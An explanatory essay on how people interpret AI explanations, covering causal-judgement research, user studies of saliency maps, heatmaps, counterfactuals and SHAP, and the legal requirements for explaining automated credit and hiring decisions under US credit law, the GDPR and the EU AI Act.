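Samland and Waldmann (2016) offer another explanation of the experiments. The question of whether the professor caused the problem can be about what he contributed to the outcome or about whether he is accountable for it. Participants who take it to be about accountability will naturally choose the person who broke the rule. On this account, their answers should also depend on whether the professor acted intentionally and knew about the rule. Samland and Waldmann report five experiments that favour this account over two alternatives. *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* reports that norms had no influence when participants learned the causal information trial by trial, in a task that put more emphasis on how the causes worked.

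Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, compared "caused" with the more specific verb "took". They rewrote the story to say only that the professor and the assistant went to look for a pen, so participants had to infer what happened next. Participants rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 5.32 out of 7 on average when the rules forbade professors to take pens, and 3.70 when the rules permitted it. The rule made almost no difference to ratings of the statement that he took a pen, which averaged 5.82 and 5.97 respectively. One participant commented that the problem was also "at the fault of" the assistant, which suggests that this person was thinking about blame.

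This comparison has weaknesses. The researchers excluded 55 of the 126 participants for failing a comprehension check. They also acknowledge that taking a pen, unlike leaving the receptionist without one, does not depend on what the other person does. Hitchcock and Knobe's theory might therefore not predict an effect for taking a pen. Schwenkler and Sievers ran further experiments with other verbs and found the effect of norms mainly with verbs that themselves suggest something bad.

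The short-circuit is harder to explain by accountability, because people don't hold wires accountable. *Causation and norms of proper functioning* supports Hitchcock and Knobe on this point. Earlier work had found that moral violations affected causal judgements about people but not about objects. Its experiments found that causal judgements about objects are very sensitive to whether the object malfunctioned. Judgements about which alternatives were relevant showed the same pattern, as Hitchcock and Knobe's theory would predict.

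Both effects may well occur. People can easily read "caused" as "was responsible for" in a story about a professor, while the example of the wires suggests that abnormality matters even where responsibility can't apply. The two accounts differ on how norms affect an explanation. On Samland and Waldmann's account, people take "cause" to be about responsibility, and their norms help them answer that question. On Hitchcock and Knobe's account, people understand the question as a causal one, but their norms still help determine their answer.

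On both accounts, people with different norms can still agree about what would have happened if the professor had left the pen alone. Hitchcock and Knobe call such facts the causal structure, and hold that norms play no part in it. *Norms in Actual Causation* goes further and argues that the experiments don't support a normative account of causation. This fits Kasirzadeh's view that explanations track facts, and suggests a way to write them. "With 1.9 years per job, you would have had an interview" states part of the causal structure. "Your short jobs caused your rejection" also selects a cause, and people may take it to mean that the rejection was the applicant's fault.

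### Three people read the hiring figures

Suppose the applicant, a developer and a discrimination auditor all receive the company's figures. Compared with the average applicant, her job length contributed −20 points, her degree +5 and her test mark +4. Compared with applicants who had worked on short contracts, her job length contributed 0 points, her degree +5 and her test mark −2.

The applicant wants to do better next time. A recruiter looks at the comparison with short-contract applicants and tells her, "the test mark counted against you". This is true, because those applicants averaged 9 on the test and she got 8, which put her 2 points behind them. She concludes that a better mark would have got her the job.

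Even full marks on the test would not have got her an interview, since they would have raised her score only to 45. Her mistake is understandable, though. She was looking for something she could change, and the test was the part she could redo. She didn't know how much a mark was worth or whom the recruiter was comparing her with, and people seldom mention a reason unless it mattered. Her norms may also have contributed. If everyone she knows changes jobs once a year, the length of her jobs seems normal to her, and a mark below that of her peers looks like the problem.

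The recruiter could have prevented the mistake with a longer statement: "You got one mark less than the average applicant from short contracts, but full marks would still have left you five points short of an interview." The applicant might like this less. Many people think it fair for an employer to use a test, so the misleading version may be easier to accept, though it is also easier to misread.

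The developer wants to improve the program and reads the −20 as a calculation, 10 points for each of the two years the applicant fell below the average. The developer would naturally ask next whether a year should be worth 10 points. The developer will also see that the 0 only means that she and the other short-contract applicants have the same job length, while a manager might think the program ignored her job length. If the developer learns that most of her contracts simply ended, they may have reason to replace the feature with one that counts resignations.

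The auditor wants to know whether the program puts women or some other group at a disadvantage, so the relevant contrast is between groups. The company may conclude that sex made no difference because the formula doesn't include it, but the auditor will ask who tends to have short jobs. If women who applied averaged two years per job and men three and a half, with equal degrees and test marks, women would score 15 points lower on average. This applicant's −20 might then be part of a wider pattern, although one person's figures can't establish that. Comparing her with short-contract applicants would mislead the auditor if most of them were women, because it would remove the difference the auditor is looking for.

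An auditor also needs the figures as they stood when the company made the decision. Tomsett and colleagues say that explanations regenerated for an investigation should be identical to the originals. This can be hard because the reference group may have changed. If the average applicant now has four years per job, the same calculation attributes −30 to job length, although the applicant's score is still 41 and the formula is the same.

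Some of the differences between these readers are about meaning. Anyone with the formula can correct a reader who thinks that full marks would have been enough, that the −20 measures the distance to an interview, or that the 0 shows the program ignored job length. The developer and the auditor differ in the questions they ask about the same number, but both can be right about what it means.

Other differences remain even when everybody has read the figures correctly. The developer may think it reasonable to count job length because it helps predict who will leave. The applicant may reply that she shouldn't suffer for contracts that her employers chose not to renew, and the auditor may object that the rule falls mainly on women. These are disagreements about acceptance. Evidence about whether people who have had short contracts leave sooner might change some minds, but a more detailed account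 of the program would not.

A dispute about "the" cause can look like a disagreement about the program or about what the company should have done. The rejection depended on both the applicant's short jobs and the threshold of 50, since her score of 41 would have been enough with a threshold of 40. If Hitchcock and Knobe's theory carries over to hiring, a manager who regards the threshold as normal will say her job history caused the rejection, while a friend who thinks the threshold absurd will say the threshold did. To find out whether they disagree about the program, one could ask each what would have happened with a threshold of 40. If both say she would have had an interview, they are arguing about what the company should have done.

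## What do experiments show about how people read explanations?

The misreadings in the hiring example are invented, but researchers have also studied how real people read explanations. Some studies measure understanding, for instance by asking people to predict what a system will do or to find a fault in it. Others measure confidence by asking people how well they think they understand. The results can differ a lot because people can feel sure of an explanation they have misread.

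### Coloured words

A common way to explain a program that handles text is to colour each word according to its feature attribution, with stronger colours for words that counted more. Designers generally assume that people read these colours correctly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 people recruited online 150 sentences each from customer reviews, with the words shaded in red. The shading was supposed to show how much each word had influenced a program that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the program.

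The shades were in fact random, so long words were no more likely to be dark than short ones. If people rated long words higher, the colour could not be the reason.

No rating is correct for a given shade, since one person may give it a 5 and another a 4. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that predicted the 7,500 ratings from the shade and other properties of the word and sentence, while allowing for differences in how participants used the scale. If people responded only to the shade, the other properties would not improve the predictions.

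The shade of a word's highlighting had by far the strongest influence on how important people rated the word. But ratings also rose with the length of the word, up to about eight letters, and then fell. If a hiring program marked "led" and "managed" in the same shade on a CV, a reader would tend to think that "managed" had counted for more. Schuff and colleagues suspect that this is because a longer word makes a larger patch of colour. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose slowly over the session, with no sign of levelling off by the 150th sentence.

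Participants also rated strongly positive or negative words higher than neutral words in the same shade. They seem to have partly rated how much the word would have mattered to them, rather than to the AI. One participant gave a full stop a 3 and wrote that they were unsure why it would be important, even though the AI had coloured it red.

Some of these effects may not be mistakes. Participants rated a word lower when other words in its sentence were darker, and one explained a rating of 3 by saying the word seemed to be "the third darkest". Comparing a word with the others is reasonable, since each attribution is a share of a total. Treating a word as more important because it has more letters is much harder to defend.

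Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a program that supposedly checked facts. They also ran it with 60 new participants, using real attributions from Integrated Gradients. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues then ran a similar study on Wikipedia sentences, showing random shades to 64 people and SHAP values to 36 (*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, 2023). The table shows which properties detectably affected ratings.

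| | English reviews, random shades | German sentences, random shades | English reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia sentences, random shades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Number of sentences already seen | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Length of the sentence | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rank of the shade within its sentence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes |

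Only word length had an effect every time, and it also had one with SHAP values. Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one, because a study with fewer ratings can miss a small effect. The Integrated Gradients study, for example, collected only 3,000 ratings of ordinary coloured text.

The 2023 study also tested whether the shade of one word affects how important its neighbour seems. The words in "New York" form a unit, but the program's explanation scores them separately. With random shades, a moderately shaded word seemed more important if the word to its left was darker and the two formed a common phrase. If the two did not form a phrase, a dark neighbour made the word seem less important. When the shades came from SHAP values instead, neighbours on the right within a phrase had an effect. Neighbouring words therefore seem to matter, but nobody can yet say in general whether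 they make a word seem more or less important.

Jacovi and colleagues claim only to show that such effects exist in one plausible setting. They also question whether explanations of text should score single words at all. That seems fair, since people normally read "New York" as a unit.

### Two attempts at a correction

With the 60 participants, Schuff and colleagues also tried to prevent the misreadings. One version of the display replaced the colours with a bar above each word. All the bars had the same width, so long words no longer had larger markings than short ones, and the effect of word length disappeared.

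Another version kept the colours but adjusted them. The researchers used their statistical model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated words darker. This removed the upward drift over the session, but word length still distorted ratings just as much, in a different way. Most of the other effects remained after both corrections, including the effect of a shade's rank within its sentence.

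Adjusting the colours also makes the display inaccurate, because two words with the same attribution can end up in different shades. The distortion is deliberate and meant to give a typical reader the right impression. But an auditor who took the shades literally would get the wrong numbers, as would any reader who doesn't share the typical reader's bias. The bars avoid this problem because they change only how the numbers look.

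### Expecting a program to decide as a person would

The participant who doubted that a full stop could be important was judging the program by human standards. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people generally do this. In their account, people start by expecting a system to give the answer they would give themselves. When they see a heatmap over a photograph, they compare it with the areas they would have marked to justify each possible answer, and move towards the answer whose areas match best.

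The theory puts this into a formula. Let P(*c*) be the probability that a reader gives to answer *c* before seeing the heatmap. Afterwards, the probability is

P(*c* | heatmap) = P(*c*) × L(*c*) / Σ P(*c*′) × L(*c*′)

where the sum runs over all the possible answers, and

L(*c*) = λ × exp[−λ × (1 − similarity)]

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the heatmap matches the areas people would mark for answer *c*. The number λ determines how much a mismatch counts, and the researchers estimate it from people's answers.

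Suppose a photograph could show a toaster or a quill pen, and a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the network answered "toaster" and a 30% chance that it answered "quill". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.3 to the area the reader would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the area they would mark for a quill. If λ is 4, L is about 7.4 times as large for the quill, because exp(4 × 0.5) ≈ 7.4. The reader's probability for "quill" then rises from 30% to (0.3 × 7.4) / (0.3 × 7.4 + 0.7), or about 76%.

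Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs. A network had classified 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants saw the true label and one other, and predicted which one the network would choose. Forty-one people did this without heatmaps and 46 did it with them. Another 137 people outlined the areas they thought mattered for one label or the other, and the researchers used these outlines as the human markings that the formula needs.

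This test measures understanding by checking each prediction against the network's answer. Without heatmaps, people predicted in 73% of cases that the network would be right, although it was right on only about a third of these photographs. Heatmaps raised the accuracy of people's predictions by about 14 percentage points where the network was wrong and lowered it slightly where the network was right. Accuracy rose by 8 points on average, but people did worse with the heatmap on 33 of the 89 photographs.

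The theory predicted these results well. For each photograph, the researchers compared how often people's predictions matched the network with how often the formula predicted they would, and found a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Some of this success probably comes from P(*c*), which the researchers took from the answers of people who saw no heatmap. The comparison with human markings also helped, since the formula's predictions were significantly worse without it.

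The 73% figure is less convincing as evidence that people project their own judgements onto the network. The photographs were easy for people, so they would usually have chosen the true label themselves. Someone who simply believed that image-recognition networks are accurate would have answered the same way.

If the theory is right, it also suggests when a faithful heatmap will teach people little. For example, one program told wolves from huskies by the snow. A heatmap that highlights snow doesn't resemble what a reader would mark for either animal, so L is about the same for both answers and cancels out. The reader still expects the same answer as before seeing the heatmap. A careful reader might notice something odd, but the formula doesn't capture that because it covers only which answer people predict.

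### From the program to the world

A person can correctly understand what would have changed a program's output and still draw a false conclusion about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. Some participants were told nothing about AI. Others were told that an AI system had used nine features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year. The rest were also given a counterfactual explanation for each feature, such as that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

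The researchers chose features with different relationships to pay. An advanced degree might well raise someone's salary, while an office plant almost certainly wouldn't. People who rent penthouses tend to earn a lot, but they rent them because they are rich. Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with each feature to have higher salaries, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of earning more. The second rating was meant to measure their beliefs about what causes higher pay.

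People who saw counterfactual explanations gave higher recommendations than people in either of the other groups. They did not expect the features to go together with high salaries any more than people who had seen only the prediction did, so they hadn't merely come to think of the features as better predictors. The explanations made no significant difference for a degree or working in a particular sector, perhaps because people already thought these affect pay.

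The effect was small, and the experiment had too few participants to measure it reliably. Tešić and Hahn therefore repeated it with 271 people and found the same increase. This time, about half the participants in each group also read a note warning that a factor correlated with salary may not affect it. For people who saw counterfactual explanations, the note added that the explanations describe correlations the AI system has found, not what causes a higher salary. In that group, the note lowered the recommendations to about the same level as among people who had seen only the prediction.

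Unlike the adjusted colours, the note left the explanations unchanged and only described what they were about. It is also easy to add. The hiring company could write, "With 1.9 years per job, you would have had an interview. This does not mean that people who stay longer do better work." The evidence comes from ratings about an imaginary friend, and an applicant who badly wants a job may pay less attention to a note. But the mistake the note addresses is natural, since people often use such statements to talk about causes.

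### Feeling sure of an explanation

Experts can misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools to examine a model that predicted whether people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000. Five of them used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can inspect each curve on a chart.

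The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For instance, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing ages. This made the predicted chance of a high income jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong. One wrote that 38 seemed to have the most positive influence on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that the same kind of government job appeared under three names.

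On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Much of that confidence was probably misplaced, because few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. The missed problems alone would not show this, since a person can read a chart correctly without suspecting the data behind it. Several participants trusted the tools because they were popular. One admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that the tool displayed them for a reason.

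The researchers then surveyed 197 people who had experience of machine learning. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the charts. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to deploy the model. One of them wrote that education, full-time work, marriage and race together indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense".

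About two-thirds of all survey participants thought the model was ready for use. Some invented reasons for odd results in the ordinary charts as well. One said that widowed people are likely to earn more because they inherit assets. People are good at finding a story that fits a chart, so their sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether the chart is right.

Participants who used the additive model answered more factual questions about the charts correctly than those who used SHAP, and they were also more confident. This somewhat supports Rudin's preference for models that people can inspect directly, although an additive model that is easy to read can still contain a false spike at 38.

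*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether a language model could help people with such charts. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an explanation of each chart in ordinary language. The 128 participants saw charts from seven scenarios, which used five explanation methods in total, including SHAP, LIME and heatmaps. They saw the charts with and without the text and rated their understanding and their trust in the system on five-point scales.

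The text raised felt understanding by 0.35 points and felt trust by 0.26. Both ratings improved in all seven scenarios, and people who had seen the fewest such explanations before gained the most. The researchers estimated that part of the increase in trust resulted from the increase in felt understanding. This is plausible, but they didn't vary felt understanding separately, so the data can't establish which caused which.

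Nobody tested whether the participants understood the charts better. Fluent text might help people understand a chart, or it might only make them feel that they do. The results from data scientists make the second possibility hard to dismiss. The text is also another possible source of error, since a language model could misread the chart or accurately describe a chart that misrepresents the program. More trust is good only if the system deserves it. Truss and colleagues cite research in which incorrect explanations led people to adopt faulty reasoning, even when the AI's advice was right.

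A better experiment would use questions with correct answers. For example, researchers could ask readers of the hiring figures whether full marks in the test would have been enough to get the applicant an interview. If more people answered correctly after reading the added text, the text would have improved their understanding.

### How much readers differ

The effect of word length appeared among both English and German speakers, with several kinds of text and with both random and real attributions. It is the best candidate for an error that almost everyone makes, but the studies show a tendency across groups of laypeople, and some individuals may not make the error. The 73% figure and the advice to Tom are also group results from laypeople, and they have fewer replications.

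Training seems to affect how people read explanations. Truss and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in numbers. It compared 96 students on an AI course with 53 people recruited online who had no knowledge of programming or AI. Both groups watched three robots carry out the same actions. One robot gave reasons for its actions in words, another only announced what it was doing, and the third displayed numbers without labels. The numbers were the scores that the algorithm controlling all three robots gave each possible action, without the reasons for those scores.

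Both groups thought highly of the robot that gave reasons, but they differed more about the other two. The AI students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, but still ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. Many believed the numbers would help them find faults, even though they couldn't say what the numbers meant. People without an AI background generally preferred the robot with the announcements, because they could confirm that it was doing what it said. They didn't clearly favor either robot on intelligence, and some took the robot with the numbers to be intelligent because they couldn't follow it.

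Both groups therefore made a similar mistake for different reasons. The students associated numbers with a method they could work out later, while the others associated them with an intelligence beyond their own. Knowing about AI didn't prevent the students' mistake, and it may have made them more willing to read a diagnosis into numbers that didn't provide one. However, one group was university students and the other was paid online workers, so AI training may not explain the whole difference between them.

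Other evidence on expertise is mixed. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, the rearranged charts were less likely to mislead the more experienced data scientists. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) reports that experienced participants generally found explanation tools easy to understand, but only one of the less experienced participants did. This finding is also about felt understanding, and the result of 2.5 problems out of six is a reason to be cautious about experts who find a tool easy. The more experienced participants also wanted explanations of AI-powered software about as much as the others did.

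General skill at reading charts may matter less than one would expect. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) included students who knew little about fungi, the subject of the model they were examining. Their skill at reading infographics made no significant difference to how they interpreted the explanations. They found the explanations insufficient because these covered only what was visible in the picture. Someone who doesn't know which parts of a mushroom matter for identifying it won't learn much from seeing some of them highlighted.

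These comparisons mostly involve people with different training. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) examined whether laypeople differ enough among themselves to need different explanations. They asked 149 people aged 18 to 67 to check a program that flagged offensive internet comments. For each comment, the display highlighted the ten words that LIME ranked as most important and showed their weights in a bar chart. Participants could correct the program's verdict and change the weights.

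The researchers recorded each person's age, gender, previous experience with AI and scores on five personality traits. They then looked for links with how much people used the explanations, how well they felt they understood them, how well they actually understood them, and how much they trusted the system. Only age and openness (curiosity and receptiveness to new ideas) were related to any of these outcomes. Both were related to actual understanding, but neither predicted felt understanding or trust.

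With eight characteristics and four outcomes, there were 32 possible links, so the two that the study found should be replicated before anyone relies on them. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that researchers should question efforts to personalise explanations according to fine details about users. Their sample was large enough to detect fairly modest effects, so the lack of other links is more informative than it would be in a small study. But the study covers only one task and one kind of explanation, and it couldn't show whether a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer would have read the display differently.

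Laypeople may read explanations in fairly similar ways and still differ from specialists. If so, a company that writes to rejected applicants might gain more by testing one letter for common misreadings than by writing a version for each personality. It would still need a different document for its auditor.

People's preferences vary more with their situation. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, asked people which explanations they preferred for targeted advertisements and for loan decisions. Counterfactual explanations were generally unpopular, but less so after a bad outcome such as a refused loan. People who had applied for a loan preferred specific details, such as individual features of their file. For advertisements, participants preferred broader categories, such as a general interest in sport.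 People who scored higher on a test of deliberate thinking had a stronger preference for specific details in general.

These findings show which explanations people accept, but not whether people understood them. Ramon and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations were most welcome among people who had just been refused something, who are also the most likely to act on them. Tešić and Hahn's participants were more willing to recommend an office plant after reading counterfactual explanations. A refusal letter that uses them should therefore probably include the note about correlations.

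## Do laws and standards ask for truth or for understanding?

Refusal letters are already a legal matter. American lenders have to give reasons when they turn down an application, and European law gives people a similar right. Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = 5 × (average age of open credit accounts, in years) − 10 × (late payments in the past two years)

The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 25. One applicant has never paid late. She has a ten-year-old credit card she seldom uses and two cards she opened a year ago, so her accounts are four years old on average. She scores 20, and the lender refuses the loan.

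The lender might write, "We refused your application because of the average age of your credit accounts." The statement is true, but she takes it to mean that her accounts are too old and closes the ten-year-old card. The average drops to one year and her score falls to 5. If she had kept all three cards for another year, the average would have reached five years and she would have got the loan.

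Or the lender might write, "We refused your application because your income is too low for the amount you asked for." She understands this at once, but the formula doesn't use income. She takes on evening work and reapplies three months later, and the lender refuses her again.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is an American law against discrimination in lending. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, sets out what the Act requires of a lender that refuses credit. The lender must give the applicant specific reasons in writing or tell her how to get them. Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, adds that these must be the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score, which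 would be true and easy to understand but would leave out what lowered the score.

The Official Interpretations that accompany Regulation B require a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored, and it must include every one that was a principal reason. Regulation B includes sample forms with common reasons for lenders to tick, but if the real reason isn't listed, ticking the closest one is not enough. The letter about income therefore breaches Regulation B, however clearly the lender words it.

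The letter about account age probably complies. The Official Interpretations do not require a lender to describe "how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". They give "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. An applicant who reads those words may not know whether the lender thinks her car is too old or too new.

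The CFPB says the notices discourage discrimination, because lenders know they must explain their decisions, and help consumers improve their credit or correct mistakes. A true list of factors can serve the first purpose even if the applicant misreads it, because a lawyer or regulator may read it correctly. The second purpose depends on the applicant understanding the reasons, and the letter about account age defeats that purpose.

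A true statement can also fail to meet a legal requirement because it answers a different question. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. The CFPB points out that this list doesn't satisfy ECOA. A factor may have lowered the score without being a main reason for the refusal.

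The Official Interpretations give lenders some choice in how they find the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. These comparisons can give different answers, as they did for the high-income borrower in Merrick and Taly's example, so two lenders using the same formula could give the same person different reasons, and both letters could be accurate and lawful.

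### What remains of the American guidance

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that these duties apply even when a model is so complex that the lender can't identify the reasons for its decisions. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then can't give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own methods is no defense. In a footnote, the CFPB adds that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model. Lenders who rely on them must be able to validate the approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. On this view, a lender can't copy the top factors from SHAP into a letter and assume they are true.

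In a second circular, CFPB (2023) said that lenders that use AI also may not rely on the reasons in the sample forms when those reasons are inaccurate or too vague.

Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew many of the guidance documents the agency had issued since 2011. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* says the 2022 circular was withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2023 circular.

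The withdrawal left ECOA, Regulation B and the Official Interpretations in place. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, stresses that companies must still follow the law and that people can still sue them. It adds that lawyers can still cite the old guidance for its reasoning. NCLC has an interest in saying so, but it is right that the law still applies, because an agency can't repeal a statute by withdrawing its guidance on it.

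The main conclusion of the 2022 circular seems to hold even without the circular, because the duty to give accurate reasons has no exception for complicated models. The footnote on post-hoc methods is less secure, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons but doesn't specify how a lender should show that an approximation is accurate enough. A lender that explains a neural network with SHAP therefore has less official guidance in late 2026 than it had two years earlier.

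### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that affect them significantly. The phrase combines accuracy and intelligibility. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided what it means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

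A phone company in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a mobile contract for 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet (D&B), a credit agency, had automatically assessed her as insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more, and lost in 2019. D&B had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the court found that this didn't enable her to understand how D&B had arrived at her score.

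D&B gave CK no further information, and the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because they thought D&B had already done enough. CK challenged their decision before Vienna's administrative court. The court noticed that the information D&B had given her, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment used to turn her down had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court thought there were clear signs that D&B's information was contrary to the facts.

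The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what D&B should disclose at a minimum:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

D&B should also provide a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

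The Court began by comparing the word "meaningful" across the official translations. The Dutch text uses a word for "useful", the Romanian a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish texts emphasise importance. The German and English words can mean either that information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

Its ruling therefore makes both demands. A company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must therefore be true, and the letter about income would breach this requirement. The company must also give the explanation in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", which depends on the reader.

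A company that hands over a complex formula fails the second demand, even if the formula is exactly what it used. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse, which is close to what the CFPB had concluded about American law in 2022. The lender's formula in the loan example isn't complex, so the judgment might not rule it out. But to understand it, the applicant would still have to know how the lender calculated an average and that only open accounts count.

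The letter about account age would probably fall short, because it identifies the data the lender used but doesn't let an applicant work out how the lender used them. The Court wrote that a person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union that does not bind the Court, adds that the person must also understand how the company used them. The GDPR obliges companies to take appropriate measures to be clear, and some people misread even a clear letter. One applicant's mistake therefore wouldn't by itself prove a breach, but this misreading is easy to foresee.

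The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The lender could give such a counterfactual explanation by writing, "Your open accounts are four years old on average. If the average had been five years, we would have lent to you." The applicant would then be much less likely to close her oldest card.

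A company can still choose a convenient counterfactual when several are true. Kenji's employer, for example, could mention his experience and not his race. American credit law addresses this problem more directly by forbidding lenders to leave out a principal reason. Under the GDPR, the employer would still have to let Kenji understand which of his data it had used. If race was among them, that should alert him, but he would not learn from it that his race could have changed the result.

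### Who gets to check the explanation

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to determine whether D&B had based its decision on what it told her. The Court of Justice gave no direct answer and instead addressed her right to check that her personal data are correct, which comes from another part of Article 15. A person can confirm that a lender has the correct account ages on file without knowing whether the lender used them.

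The Court said that CK has a right to see the profile D&B supplied to the phone company, if D&B had withheld it, and that D&B has to explain why the actual result contradicted the favourable one it had sent her. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum or order D&B to show CK other people's scores.

D&B had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that such a blanket rule conflicts with the GDPR. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

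CK therefore has a right to a true explanation but may not be able to verify it herself. This is a reasonable compromise if the authority has the skill and time to test the company's claim, for example by running the program on altered files. An authority that only reads the explanation can verify it little better than CK can.

### Two articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them. A software firm that sells a scoring program is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including programs that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants.

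The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Interpretation here is something an audience does, as in Kasirzadeh's account. The Act specifies deployers as the audience and adds a practical test of whether they can use the output appropriately.

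Article 13 also requires the instructions that come with a system to be "correct" and "complete" as well as "clear" and "comprehensible to deployers". Where applicable, they must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This wording seems to require a provider to describe such an ability if the system has one, but it doesn't clearly require every system to have one.

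If the software firm wrote in its instructions that the scoring program counted income, the instructions would be incorrect and the firm would breach Article 13. If the instructions were right and an employee at the bank put the wrong reason in the letter, the firm would have done nothing wrong, because Article 13 doesn't govern what the bank tells the applicant.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of an AI system. The right covers decisions based on the output of most systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken".

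This right covers some cases that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR may miss. Suppose a loan officer looks at the program's score, talks to the applicant and then refuses the loan. The decision might not be solely automated, but it could still be based on the program's output. A true explanation would then have to cover both the program's part and the officer's, which can't be found by examining the formula. Article 86 doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right elsewhere.

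Article 86 has no equivalent of "correct" in Article 13 or "accurately" in the American rules. Read literally, it requires only that explanations be clear and meaningful. The letter about account age would probably breach it, since a reader can't tell whether her accounts are too old or too new. The letter about income is clear, but it would be strange if a law that grants a right to an explanation allowed deployers to invent one. The Court read accuracy into "meaningful" in the GDPR, and it could do the same here. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A false explanation would lead them to challenge the wrong thing.

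The two articles take effect on different dates. Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days before that date. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that fall under EU product-safety laws. The legislators cited delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

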